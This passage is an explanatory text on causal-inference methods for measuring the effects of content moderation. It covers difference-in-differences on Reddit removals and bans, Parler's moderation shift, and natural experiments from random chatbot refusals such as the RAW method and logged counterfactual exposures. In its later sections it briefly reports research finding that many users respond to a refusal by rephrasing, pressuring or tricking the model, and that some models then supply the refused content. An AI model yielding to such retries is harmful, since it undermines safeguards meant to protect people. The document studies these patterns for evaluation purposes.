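change      = (conditions after − conditions before) + effect
```

The analyst has to assume that the user's tendency stays the same, but doesn't have to observe it. Conditions are the things that do change, such as the news, the season and the user's mood. The comparison can't separate their influence from the effect of the intervention.

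*Difference-in-differences* removes the effect of conditions that everyone shares. The analyst subtracts the change in a group that didn't get the intervention from the change in the group that did. Suppose warned users go from breaking the rules in 10% of their comments to 6%, while other users go from 4% to 3%. The estimated effect is −4 − (−1), or −3 percentage points. It doesn't matter that the warned users started out worse. As *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains, the untreated group's change stands in for every unobserved influence over time except the treatment.

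This works under an assumption called *parallel trends*: without the treatment, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. In potential outcomes, where (0) means "without the treatment", that is:

```
average of [after(0) − before(0)], treated group
   = average of [after(0) − before(0)], untreated group
```

*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) lists two further conditions. People must not react to the treatment before it happens, and the untreated group's recorded outcomes must be what they would have been without any treatment. The difference in differences then equals the treatment's effect on the treated group.

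An analyst can check whether two groups changed in parallel before the treatment, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The assumption that they would have is least believable when the treatment responds to something temporary, as moderation usually does. Moderators step in when someone has just written something awful, which may well be unusually bad for that person. The person's behaviour would probably have improved by the next day anyway.

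### Removed comments on Reddit

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* studies this problem on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Moderators there removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, and the researchers wanted to know whether the commenters behaved better afterwards.

They began with an *interrupted time series*, which fits one line to behaviour before an event and another to behaviour after it, and attributes the break between them to the event:

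```
y(i) = β0 + β1·i + β2·x(i) + β3·i·x(i)
```

Here i is the position of a user's comment relative to the event, and x is 0 before the event and 1 after. β1 is the existing trend, β2 is the jump at the event, and β3 is the change in slope. For each of 2,752 removals, the researchers used ten of the user's comments from before and ten from after, all from threads other than the one where the removal happened. Users broke fewer rules afterwards, swore less, posted more often and won more arguments.

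However, these users had been breaking more and more rules before the removal. The equation assumes that this increase would have continued, so someone who merely calmed down would appear to have improved a great deal. It also can't separate the effect of having a comment removed from the effect of having just written it.

The researchers used the moderators' delay to separate them. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. Those comments came after the outburst but before the punishment. The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with their first comment after it.

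People also calm down with time, so each of these users needed a control. Suppose moderators remove Ann's comment after two hours and Ben's after two and a half. Ben's comments just before and just after the two-hour mark show how people change before any removal. Ann's change minus Ben's change is the estimated effect of removal. This is a difference-in-differences in which everyone eventually has a comment removed, but at different times.

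| Outcome | Time series (2,752 removals) | Delay, other threads (775 matched removals) | Delay, same thread (1,139 matched removals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that moderators removed | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Swearing | Fell | No clear change | No clear change |
| Comments that changed the poster's mind | Rose | No clear change | Groups already differed beforehand |
| Upvotes minus downvotes | Rose | No clear change | No clear change |
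| Comment length | Rose | No clear change | Rose in both groups |

Only the reduction in rule-breaking held up. The researchers present it through graphs and significance tests, so the evidence is firmer on its direction than its size. In both settings, the difference from the control group was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. The researchers tested seven measures in each setting and call the study exploratory, so one such result could easily be due to chance. Two results that agree are more persuasive, especially since Facebook's deletions also reduced later violations.

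Without controls, the rise in comment length within the same thread would have looked like an effect of removal, but comment length also rose among the controls. In an early version of the analysis without controls, rule-breaking even appeared to increase eventually.

The other null results are weaker evidence. The delay method uses a single comment on each side of the removal, and its samples are much smaller. It also covers different people, because the time series excluded anyone who commented while waiting for the removal, and those people broke the rules far more often. Removal may still reduce swearing by an amount this study could not detect.

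The method assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the user's behaviour, which would be false if moderators dealt with the worst comments first. The researchers matched users with similar delays and found that rule-breaking before the removal was similar in the two groups. But the matched users had unequal time to write their next comment. Ann had up to a week after the removal, while Ben had only the half hour before moderators got to him. Ann may have had longer to cool off, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of removal. Comparing only comments written equally soon after the two-hour mark would fix this.

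A chatbot filter that blocks in real time leaves no such delay, but account warnings and bans may if they follow a later review. An analyst could compare users' behavior between the flagged conversation and the warning with their behavior after the warning, using people still waiting for theirs as controls.

### Adding a conversation to a removal

*Taming Toxic Talk* is the randomised trial in which chatbots talked to Reddit users about their toxic comments. All participants, including the control group, had a comment removed before they were invited. The trial therefore compares removal plus a conversation with removal alone, so its null result doesn't conflict with the finding that removal reduces rule-breaking on ChangeMyView.

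The researchers invited 7,393 people from seven communities, and 893 agreed. They randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and followed everyone's behaviour for four weeks after the removal. Random assignment meant they didn't have to assume parallel trends.

Judged by the conversations alone, the intervention would have looked much more effective. In the second of two waves, after the researchers had made the chatbots less condescending, about a third of conversations included some self-reflection, and some users promised to do better. Yet people who had reflective conversations changed their behaviour no more than those who didn't. One explanation the researchers favour is that the reflective participants rarely posted toxic comments to begin with, so they had little to improve. Participants could also ignore the intervention without consequence, unlike a removal or a ban.

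### Reddit's Great Ban

On 29 June 2020, Reddit announced that it was closing about 2,000 communities because of persistent hate speech and toxicity. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) followed regular members of 15 of the most popular ones. Members could no longer post there after the ban, so the researchers measured what they wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after it. Software scored the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 1.

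The control group came from r/askreddit, r/worldnews and r/politics, three large communities that were not banned. The researchers chose these communities because keywords typical of the banned ones came up there often, and they excluded anyone who had also commented in a banned community.

| | Members of banned communities | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Users active before the ban | 16,540 | 16,937 |
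| Share who stopped posting on Reddit | 15.6% | 1.8% |
| Earlier toxicity of those who left | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| Toxicity of those who stayed, before | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Toxicity of those who stayed, after | 0.141 | 0.119 |

Cima and colleagues estimate the effect on those who stayed at −0.006, a fall of 4.1%. (Subtracting the rounded averages in the table gives −0.005.) This estimate leaves out the ban's most direct effect, which was to close the communities where the same members had posted 2.2 million comments in the months before it.

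The −0.006 estimate is fragile even as a measure of behaviour elsewhere on Reddit. The researchers report a reduction for all 15 communities, but their own averages show that toxicity rose among the remaining members of three communities and stayed level among those of r/the_donald, the second largest. Their regression may weight the data differently from the averages, but then the direction of the effect in those communities depends on the weighting.

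The two groups' toxicity had moved in parallel in the months before the ban. But the protests over George Floyd's murder were under way by the time of the ban, and they may not have affected members of r/the_donald and readers of r/askreddit equally. Some of the communities also went quiet or closed before the official date, so part of the "before" period should be counted as "after". Counting it as "before" would make the ban's effect look too small.

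Difference-in-differences also requires that the treatment doesn't affect the control group. Cima and colleagues argue that the ban didn't, because no user belonged to both groups. But people from the banned communities could still start arguments in r/politics. If that made the control users more toxic, the ban would look more effective than it was.

The average change was small, but some users changed much more, in both directions. About 5% of the remaining members had their toxicity score rise by more than 0.1, which is roughly 70% of the average score. Among users whose score moved by more than 0.25 either way, the increases outweighed the decreases in 11 of the 15 communities. Changes that large were much rarer in the control communities, at about 0.2% of users or fewer. The pattern persisted among people who posted steadily, whose averages are less erratic than those of users with only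 a few comments. Cima and colleagues attribute it to resentment. Most of the users who became more toxic didn't post more than before, which limited the damage.

### When people leave

Departures can make a community look less toxic even if nobody's behaviour changes. Average toxicity was 0.150 among everyone active before the ban, including those who later left, and 0.141 among those still active afterwards. A third of that fall comes from the more toxic members leaving.

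Cima and colleagues avoid this by comparing people who stayed with their own earlier behaviour. But the result applies only to those people, and the ban helped determine who they were. Those who stayed had tolerated losing a favourite community, which the control users never faced. The people the ban angered most may have left, which would make the reaction to it look milder than it was.

The figure for those who stayed understates the reduction in toxicity on Reddit, because those who left now contribute nothing there. It could overstate the reduction across all platforms, depending on what those who left did next. There were 5.4 people who stayed for each one who left, so a rise of about 0.033 in the average toxicity of those who left, from 0.167 to 0.20, would cancel out the improvement, assuming they posted as much as before. Earlier research that Cima and colleagues cite found that people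 who moved to other platforms after a ban usually posted much less, but that some became far more toxic.

The same problem affects chatbot logs. An analyst who follows only the accounts that remain active would count a blocked fraudster's move to another chatbot as a success. Comparing how many flagged and unflagged users leave would at least show how large the problem could be.

### Changes that reach everyone at once

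When a platform changes its rules for everyone, no untreated users are left to serve as controls. Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, used Twitter as the control instead. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, went offline in January 2021 after the Capitol riot and came back a month later with stricter moderation. The researchers compared the change in toxicity on Parler with the change in toxicity in a random sample of Twitter posts.

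Toxicity on Parler fell by 0.081 relative to Twitter (95% interval 0.072 to 0.091), about three-quarters of the original gap between the two platforms. The interval is narrow because the sample of posts is so large, and it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the trends were parallel. The "before" period covers a presidential election and ends with the riot, and toxicity in a random sample of tweets seems unlikely to have moved in parallel with toxicity on Parler during either event. The later posts also come from only 432,654 of the 4 million users in the original sample, so departures could explain part of the fall.

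A chatbot developer usually can't get a competitor's logs, but it may be able to compare its own users with each other. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, starts from the fact that a new model improves more at some tasks than others, so a programmer and a novelist using the same version may experience different quality.

For each user, Tribbia averages the model's quality across tasks, weighting each task by its share of the user's activity. In his synthetic data, coding quality rises to 4.41 and creative writing quality to 3.77. Someone who spends 80% of their time coding and the rest writing would get an average of 4.28, while someone with the opposite mix would get 3.90. He then subtracts the average for all users of that version and tests whether people above it use the product more. The subtraction removes the influence of launch publicity and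 anything else that affects everyone on a version.

The shares come from the weeks before the update and stay fixed. Otherwise, people who took up coding because the new model was good at it would appear to have been highly exposed all along, and the measure of exposure would partly reflect their response to the update.

Tribbia, who works at Google, simulated 100,000 users and three model versions, and tested the method on a sample of 2,000 of them. He planted an effect of 1.0 on the chance that a user was active, and the method recovered 81% to 88% of it. Using up-to-date shares recovered only 62%, and ignoring the differences between versions recovered 63%. Most of the method's shortfall comes from noise in the shares, and correcting for this noise gave an estimate of 1.017, with an interval of 0.915 to 1.109.

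The correction doesn't work for every outcome. For session length, the uncorrected estimate was 99% of the planted effect, and the corrected estimate was too large. For the risk that users would leave, even the uncorrected estimate was too large, at 136% of the planted effect, although its interval was wide enough to include the true value.

These tests show that the calculation works if its main assumption holds: without the update, people with different task mixes would have followed similar paths, apart from differences the analyst can control for. Tribbia generated the users himself, so his results can't show whether real programmers and novelists satisfy this assumption.

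### Measuring a filter update

The same idea could measure the effect of a filter update that tightens the rules for some categories of harm and leaves others alone, but the comparison would have to change. Tribbia's main model compares different people on the same version, controlling for their earlier engagement. People who ask for malware and people who ask for help with harassment probably cause different amounts of harm under any filter. The analyst would therefore need to compare how each group's harm changes when the filter does. This makes the method a difference-in-differences in which some groups get a larger dose of the update than others.

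Suppose an update raises the share of malware requests that the filter blocks from 50% to 80%, while the share for harassment stays at 50%. As with the malicious conversations in the earlier invented example, harm follows 30% of unblocked requests and 6% of blocked ones. In the same month, a news event raises everyone's harm rate by 3 percentage points.

| | Mostly malware | Mostly harassment |
|---|---|---|
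| Malware share of risky requests before the update | 80% | 20% |
| Share blocked, before → after | 50% → 74% | 50% → 56% |
| Harm rate, before → after | 18% → 15.24% | 18% → 19.56% |
| Change in harm | −2.76 points | +1.56 points |

```
effect per block = (−2.76 − 1.56) / (24 − 6 points more blocked)
                 = −4.32 / 0.18
                 = −24 points
```

This is the true effect. In a simple before-and-after comparison of two equally large groups, harm would fall by 0.6 points and blocks would rise by 15 points, giving an estimate of only −4 points per block.

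To do this with real logs, the developer would have to know how much the update tightened each category. Block rates in live traffic wouldn't show this reliably, because users reword their requests once the filter gets stricter. Running the old and new filters on the same set of requests from before the update would give a better measure.

The developer would also need each user's mix of requests from before the update. In Tribbia's simulation, estimates using three weeks of history recovered 78% of the effect, and those using seven weeks recovered 87%. Risky requests are much rarer than coding or writing tasks, and a user who has sent only one would seem to make only that type of risky request. The analyst would probably need months of data to estimate each type's share usefully, or could instead sort users into broad groups by what they use the chatbot for.

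The tightening also has to be uneven. If the filter became equally strict about malware and harassment, blocks would increase equally for both groups in the example, leaving no difference to compare. The developer could instead compare people who send many risky requests with people who send few, but these groups' trends are much less likely to be parallel.

Parallel trends would be the hardest condition to meet even with an uneven update, because developers don't choose which categories to tighten at random. They may well tighten the malware rules because malware is getting worse. If harm in the malware group would have risen 2 points more than in the other group without the update, the estimate shrinks from −24 to −12.9, and the filter looks about half as effective as it is. If the developer was instead reacting to a brief spike that was about to fade by 2 points, the estimate becomes −35.1.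 This is the same problem as in the ChangeMyView example, except that the intervention comes when a whole category of requests, rather than a single user, is at its worst. Comparing the two groups over the months before the update would help reveal either pattern.

When an update tightens several categories at once, its measured effect combines effects that may differ in size. For example, blocking a malware request may prevent more harm than blocking a scam request, so the combined effect may not predict what tightening either category alone would do.

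Finally, the developer needs a record of harm that it can link to individual users, which ordinary chatbot logs don't contain. Even with such a record, users who react to the stricter filter by opening a new account drop out of the analysis, because the new account has no earlier history.

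## Refusals in chatbot logs: random sampling as a natural experiment

A classifier usually gives the same result for the same text, but a chatbot's own model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. If the first few tokens form an apology, the rest of the reply will probably be a refusal. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. At 1, the model uses these probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

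Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same prompt, 300 of them with malicious intent, and the model refuses it 40% of the time. On average it refuses 120 malicious users and 280 others, and answers 180 malicious users and 420 others. Malicious users make up 30% of both groups, so intent can't explain any later difference between the groups, even if the analyst doesn't know which users were malicious.

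This works only if nothing about the user affects the model's output except the input text. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) calls this assumption natural for stateless systems, whose output depends only on the input and internal randomness. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations violates the assumption unless the log stores those memories as part of the input.

The method also works only for prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had an AI judge label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, the five replies at temperature 1 did not all get the same label. At temperature 0, this still happened for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because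 of hardware rounding and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

Running each prompt five times misses some of the variation, because a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time gets five refusals in a row 59% of the time. Even so, the prompts with the most mixed results were largely requests for copyrighted text, while the models' decisions on self-harm requests hardly ever changed. The natural experiment therefore provides the most data where the rules are unclear, and may provide none for the most dangerous requests.

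### From a log to an estimate

Kireyev based his method, RAW, on this variation. He applied it to two public collections of conversations, one from a research site where visitors try out different models and one from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. He analysed one model on one pool of conversations at a time and calls each combination a cell.

An AI judge labels whether the model's opening reply is a refusal. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message. Kireyev describes each prompt with an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a score from OpenAI's moderation tool for how risky the prompt is. He keeps only prompts that score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there.

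The simplest comparison pairs each refused conversation with an answered one whose embedding and risk score are nearly the same. For example, one prompt asking for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin appears ten times word for word in the GPT-4-Turbo logs. The model refused it nine times and wrote the episode once. Matching on the embedding is important because when Kireyev matched on the risk score alone, he got pairs of unrelated prompts, such as a request for code to destroy the world and an exam question about a facial nerve.

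Matching throws away every conversation that has no close partner. To use them all, Kireyev estimates a *propensity score*, the probability that a case receives the treatment given what the analyst can observe about it. Here that is the chance of a refusal, e, which a machine-learning model predicts from the embedding and the risk score. Each answered conversation then gets a weight of e/(1 − e), so that answers to prompts the model usually refuses count for more. In an invented example:

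| | Mild prompts | Harsh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 200 |
| Refused | 80 (10%) | 120 (60%) |
| Users who continue after an answer | 50% | 20% |
| Users who continue after a refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Weight of each answered conversation | 0.11 | 1.5 |

A refusal lowers the share of users who continue by 10 percentage points for both mild and harsh prompts. But 22% of all refused users continue, compared with 47% of all answered users, a raw gap of −25 points. Weighting counts the 720 answered mild prompts as 80 and the 80 answered harsh prompts as 120, to match the mix among the refusals. The weighted share for answered users is 32%, so the gap is −10 points.

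RAW also uses a second prediction, m0, the chance that a user would continue if the model answered. The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two:

```
effect on the treated
   = average of (Y − m0) over refused conversations
   − weighted average of (Y − m0) over answered conversations,
     each with weight e / (1 − e)
```

Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise. The first line compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. The second line uses the model's errors on answered conversations to correct that prediction. Kireyev's main text gives the formula for the average effect on all conversations, but his worked example uses the version for refused conversations, which is the effect he reports.

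If the outcome model is badly wrong and predicts 47% for everyone in the example, the first line gives −25 points. The second line corrects for the prediction being 15 points too high for the relevant mix of prompts, so the estimate is still −10. If the outcome model is right but the propensity model wrongly gives every prompt a 20% chance of refusal, the first line gives −10 and the correction is zero. The estimate returns to −25 only if both models are wrong in these ways.

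Kireyev splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with models trained on the other four, so that no model can memorise the conversations it predicts.

Double robustness doesn't protect against a confounder that is missing from both models. RAW therefore assumes *selection on observables*, meaning that once we account for the recorded variables (here, the embedding and the risk score), nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome. It also requires positivity, meaning that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers each kind of prompt.

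### How many users a refusal drives away

Kireyev covered 15 models in 19 cells. For 13 of them, he had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. He judged this by the number of refusals, the effective number of conversations after weighting, and the width of the interval. In seven of the 13, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The table shows those seven, followed by three exceptions.

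| Model and conversations | Risky prompts refused | Effect on share who continued | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 4% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 version | 16% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | 8% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 version | 9% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 9% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
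| Vicuna-13b | 24% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, sample of risky prompts | 13% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b | 37% | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, sample of risky prompts | 9% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat (too imprecise) | 68% | −24.5 | −36.1 to −12.9 |

Koala-13b is the model discussed earlier, whose raw gap was −21 points. Llama-2-13b-chat has the largest effect in the table, but Kireyev excluded it because the model refused 68% of risky prompts, which left few answered conversations for comparison. For nearly half of its risky prompts, the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%. At 95%, one answered conversation gets a weight of 19, so a few unusual users can shift the estimate substantially. Limiting the analysis to prompts with a predicted chance between 10% and 90% changes the effect from −24.5 to −18. Kireyev points out that the strictest models,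 whose effects a company might most want to know, can be the hardest to measure this way.

He reads the two GPT-4o estimates as evidence that the effect depends on the users as well as the model, since the same version lost 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other. That is plausible, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The same is true of the apparent decline across the three GPT-4 versions.

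The intervals are wide partly because many conversations come from repeat users. In the largest cell, 93% of conversations came from an internet address that appears more than once. If Kireyev had treated those conversations as independent, the increase for GPT-3.5-turbo would have looked statistically significant. Accounting for repeat users made its standard error more than six times larger.

### Similar prompts are not identical prompts

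The sampling argument is strong for exact copies of a prompt, but RAW also compares prompts that are only similar. In one of Kireyev's matched pairs, one prompt asks for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours, and the other asks for something harmful to say when destroying someone else's house. The embedding places them close together, but the model may well be more likely to refuse one than the other, and the users who wrote them may have different plans.

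Small differences in wording can affect whether a model refuses a request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave nine models the same requests with a benign motive, a malicious motive or no motive. The models often complied with outwardly harmless requests, such as one for classic jokes, when the motive was benign, and moved towards various forms of refusal when it was malicious. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that the identity a user gave in an introduction also affected how often ChatGPT refused politically sensitive requests.

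An embedding may barely register such a hint in a long prompt. Suppose that 1,000 prompts look the same to the embedding, but half contain a few words that give away a malicious intent. The model refuses 70% of the prompts with the hint and 30% of the others, and harm follows at the rates used in the earlier invented example:

| | Malicious, with the hint | Benign, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 500 |
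| Refused | 350 | 150 |
| Harm after a refusal | 6% | 0.2% |
| Harm after an answer | 30% | 1% |

Refusal reduced harm by 17 percentage points in the conversations that the model refused. An analyst who can't see the hint would assume that every prompt had a 50% chance of refusal and compare the refused conversations with the answered ones. Harm followed 4.3% of the refusals and 9.7% of the answers, so the analyst would estimate a reduction of 5.4 points. Refusals would look about a third as effective as they are, because the model refused dangerous people more often.

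Habits could also confound estimates of how refusals affect re-engagement. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that users quickly settle into recurring ways of writing. What users try early on is strongly correlated with both these patterns and how long they keep coming back. If some habitual phrasings also attract refusals, refusals would be correlated with leaving even if they had no effect on it. Zhu and colleagues didn't study refusals, and nobody has shown that this confounding occurs.

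The best test of RAW's assumption is to keep only pairs of prompts with nearly identical wording. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, this barely changes the matched estimate, from −11.9 to −11.7 points, which is still close to the doubly robust estimate of −13.4. That is good evidence that refusals caused conversations with this model to end. For the January 2024 version, the near-verbatim pairs give −3.3, with an interval that includes zero, while the doubly robust estimate is −9.8. Some of that gap may exist because the two estimates cover different prompts, but the −9.8 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests.

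Another weakness is that, in the three largest cells from the free chatbot, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs consist of two conversations from the same internet address. In one pair, someone submitted the same question twice in the same month, left after the refusal and stayed after the answer. If that person opened the second conversation because of the refusal, RAW counted them as lost even though they had come straight back. Kireyev says that he measures only whether people continue within a conversation. He also notes that his adjustment for repeat users corrects the margin of error, but not any influence that one conversation has on the next.

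### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Kireyev can't rule out hidden confounders, so he uses Γ (gamma), a measure by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, to calculate how strong one would have to be to overturn a result. In a perfectly matched pair, the model was equally likely to refuse either conversation. A Γ of 2 relaxes this by allowing a hidden trait to make the odds of refusal up to twice as high for one conversation as for the other.

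Suppose that exactly one user continued in each of 100 matched pairs, and that in 70 of them the user who continued was the one who got an answer. If refusals had no effect and the matching were perfect, we would expect about 50, so 70 would be very unlikely. With a Γ of 2, a hidden trait alone could produce 67 on average, so 70 would be unremarkable. The result stops being statistically significant at a Γ of about 1.6. Kireyev reports this tipping point for each cell and, following a convention in the field, treats 3 or more as strong.

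Six of his 13 main cells meet that threshold, but three do so only with pairs matched on the risk score alone. The prompts in those pairs can be about unrelated subjects, such as the facial nerve and the end of the world. For Koala-13b, one of the three, the tipping point of 3.13 belongs to a score-matched estimate of −16 points, while the doubly robust estimate is −3.1 and not significant. In that cell, prompt content seems to be the kind of confounder that Γ is meant to guard against, and the analyst left it out of the matching.

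The other three cells (the first two GPT-4 versions in the table and GPT-4o on general traffic) pass with pairs that also match on content, which is more reassuring. The highest tipping point is 6.34. By comparison, the hint of malicious intent in the invented example multiplies the odds of refusal by 5.4. A confounder of that strength is conceivable when models respond to stated motives, and it could overturn every result but one. We can't tell from Γ whether such a confounder exists.

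### If the outcome were harm

RAW could in principle use harm as its outcome, if the analyst had a record of harm that could be linked to users. But what happens after a refusal would then be much harder to interpret. A user who leaves may have given up or gone to another chatbot. Kireyev's outcome is the same in either case, but harm might not be, and no published study appears to have followed refused users to other services.

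Users who keep chatting after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied. Kireyev had an AI judge classify what they wrote next. Of the messages that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying, compared with 6.5% after an answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, persistent users often got the refused content in the next reply, which helps explain why refusals seemed to increase engagement with that model. When Kireyev limited the comparison to different users, the increase shrank from 7 points to 1.9 and was no longer significant.

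A refusal reduces harm less when users keep trying. Suppose that 30% of malicious users who get an answer go on to cause harm, compared with 6% of those who never get one. If everyone gave up after the first refusal, a refusal would reduce harm by 24 percentage points. If each refused user instead tries four more times, with a 10% chance of success each time, about 34% of them eventually get an answer. Then 14.3% of refused users cause harm, and the first refusal reduces harm by only 15.7 points.

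The analyst has to follow users across conversations to see this. If each retry happens in a new conversation and the log records harm only under the conversation that supplied the answer, the refused conversation looks almost harmless. The same refusals would then appear to reduce harm by 26 points. This error is dangerous because it most overstates the benefit of the refusals that are easiest to get around.

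Excluding people who retried, or comparing only conversations that continued in the same way, would also be a mistake. Whether someone retries depends on both the refusal and their intent, so conditioning on it makes the refused and answered groups differ in intent again. Kireyev similarly limits RAW to the first reply because, after that, refused and answered conversations have different histories and are no longer comparable without further assumptions.

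Different kinds of refusal could also affect harm differently. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed 480 people different kinds of reply and asked them to imagine a benign or a malicious motive. Participants disliked flat refusals most. Vague replies that stayed on topic without giving usable details lowered their opinion of the chatbot less than half as much. RAW combines all refusals into one treatment, although Kireyev found that short refusals by GPT-4-Turbo reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. A polite refusal might keep a fraudster in the conversation trying again, while a curt one might send them to a competitor, and we can't tell from either study which does more harm.

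Mistakes by the AI judge are another problem. If it mislabels replies at random, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. For example, if a fifth of the replies that the judge calls refusals gave malicious users what they wanted, a true reduction of 24 points would look like 19. Mistakes that are related to the outcome are worse. A judge might call a reply a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though it then gives the harmful details. If the same judge also decides whether harm occurred, and treats any conversation with a refusal as safe, refusals will appear to work by definition.

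Kireyev's two judges agreed on 89% of replies. For his seven significant results, between 24% and 51% of the labelled refusals would have to be wrong, in the worst possible way, to cancel the effect. That is at least twice the share that the second judge disputed. But using only the second judge's labels was enough to shrink the estimate for Vicuna-13b from −7.1 to −1.8 points and make it statistically insignificant.

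A natural experiment has a clear advantage over the lottery discussed earlier because the developer doesn't expose anyone to additional harm. The model would have answered those prompts anyway. But neither method helps with harms too rare to appear in the log.

### Logging the reply that nobody saw

RAW has to estimate each prompt's chance of refusal because the log contains only one reply to each prompt. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose that when a system shows each user an item, it also record at least one other item it could have shown and how likely that item was relative to the one shown. They call these records *logged counterfactual exposures*. Their proposal covers chatbots and recommendation systems, and refusals are a simple application.

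Suppose a chatbot generates two replies to each prompt, shows the first to the user and stores the second. Some prompts get two refusals and others get two answers. The analyst drops both kinds and keeps only the prompts that got one of each. The effect is then a difference between two averages:

```
effect = average outcome where the user saw a refusal
         and the stored reply was an answer
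       − average outcome where the user saw an answer
         and the stored reply was a refusal
```

Suppose the model refuses a prompt with probability q. The chance of showing a refusal and storing an answer is q × (1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is the same. So every prompt is equally likely to end up in either group, whatever its wording or its author's intent. The two groups therefore contain the same mix of intents, on average, and the analyst can compare them without an embedding, a propensity model or even the text of the prompt.

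In the example with the hint, each group would contain 105 malicious prompts and 105 benign ones. The difference in harm would be −12.4 points, the true average effect for those prompts. The hint would no longer cause bias, even though nobody has recorded it.

This figure differs from the earlier −17 because it describes a different set of people. If the model refuses a prompt with probability 50%, two sampled responses will include one refusal and one answer half the time. This falls to 18% of the time at a refusal probability of 90%, and 2% at 99%. The method therefore gives the most weight to requests that the model refuses about half the time. RAW instead estimates the effect on the conversations that the model refused, which include more clearly dangerous conversations.

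Athey and colleagues estimate the average difference between the outcome of the item shown and the outcome the other item would have had, among users whose two items differ in a chosen way. They call this a *conditional treatment-averaged causal effect*, where "treatment-averaged" means that it averages over all other differences between the items. For a chatbot, this is the effect of the model's actual refusals compared with its actual answers. A developer who wants to know the effect of shorter or friendlier refusals would have to compare those separately.

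Their paper demonstrates the idea with algebra and an invented lending platform, where software picks two fundraising pitches for each person and shows one at random. As the software relies more on a trait the analyst can't see, an estimate that adjusts for recorded traits becomes more biased. The comparison within pairs stays correct because the hidden trait is the same whichever pitch the person sees.

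The relative probabilities matter when a system favors one of its two candidates. If a ranking algorithm shows its first choice 80% of the time and its runner-up 20%, the analyst has to weight each case by one over the probability of what the system showed. Two replies drawn independently from the same chatbot need no such weights, because either one was equally likely to come first. Adding weights for the chance of refusal to these pairs would reintroduce confounding, because it would give more weight to rarely refused prompts in the refusal group and to often refused prompts in the answer group.

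### Rerunning a stored prompt

A developer that didn't store a second reply can still generate one later if it saved the prompt and the rest of the model's input. It can send that input to the same version of the model many times and count the refusals. The share of refusals estimates the propensity score without a separate model that predicts it from similar prompts.

GPT-4-Turbo refused the cartoon prompt in nine of ten conversations. RAW's propensity model, which did not treat those conversations as repeated trials of one prompt, estimated the chance of refusal at 56% for one copy and 50% for another. The answered copy therefore got a weight of about 1. If the true chance of refusal is 90%, the weight should be 9. Ten conversations are too few to establish the true chance, but 100 reruns would estimate it to within about 6 percentage points. In the example with the hint, reruns would show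 refusal rates of roughly 70% and 30%, where the embedding implied 50% for both, and weights based on those rates would give the correct estimate of −17 points.

A small number of reruns creates a subtler error. The weights depend on one divided by a probability, and chance errors in the estimated probability make this ratio too large on average. Athey and colleagues solve the problem by not fixing the number of reruns in advance. The analyst keeps going until the original outcome (a refusal or an answer) has come up a set number of times:

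```
r = number of times the original outcome must recur
N = number of reruns this takes

average of N / r  =  1 / (probability of the original outcome)
```

This holds exactly for any r. For an answered conversation, N/r − 1 is an unbiased estimate of the weight e/(1 − e) in RAW. If the model answers a prompt only 10% of the time and r is 5, the analyst will need about 50 reruns. The number of reruns rises quickly as answers become rarer, so Athey and colleagues recommend dropping prompts whose outcome is almost certain. An analyst using RAW has to drop them too, but reruns would show which ones they are.

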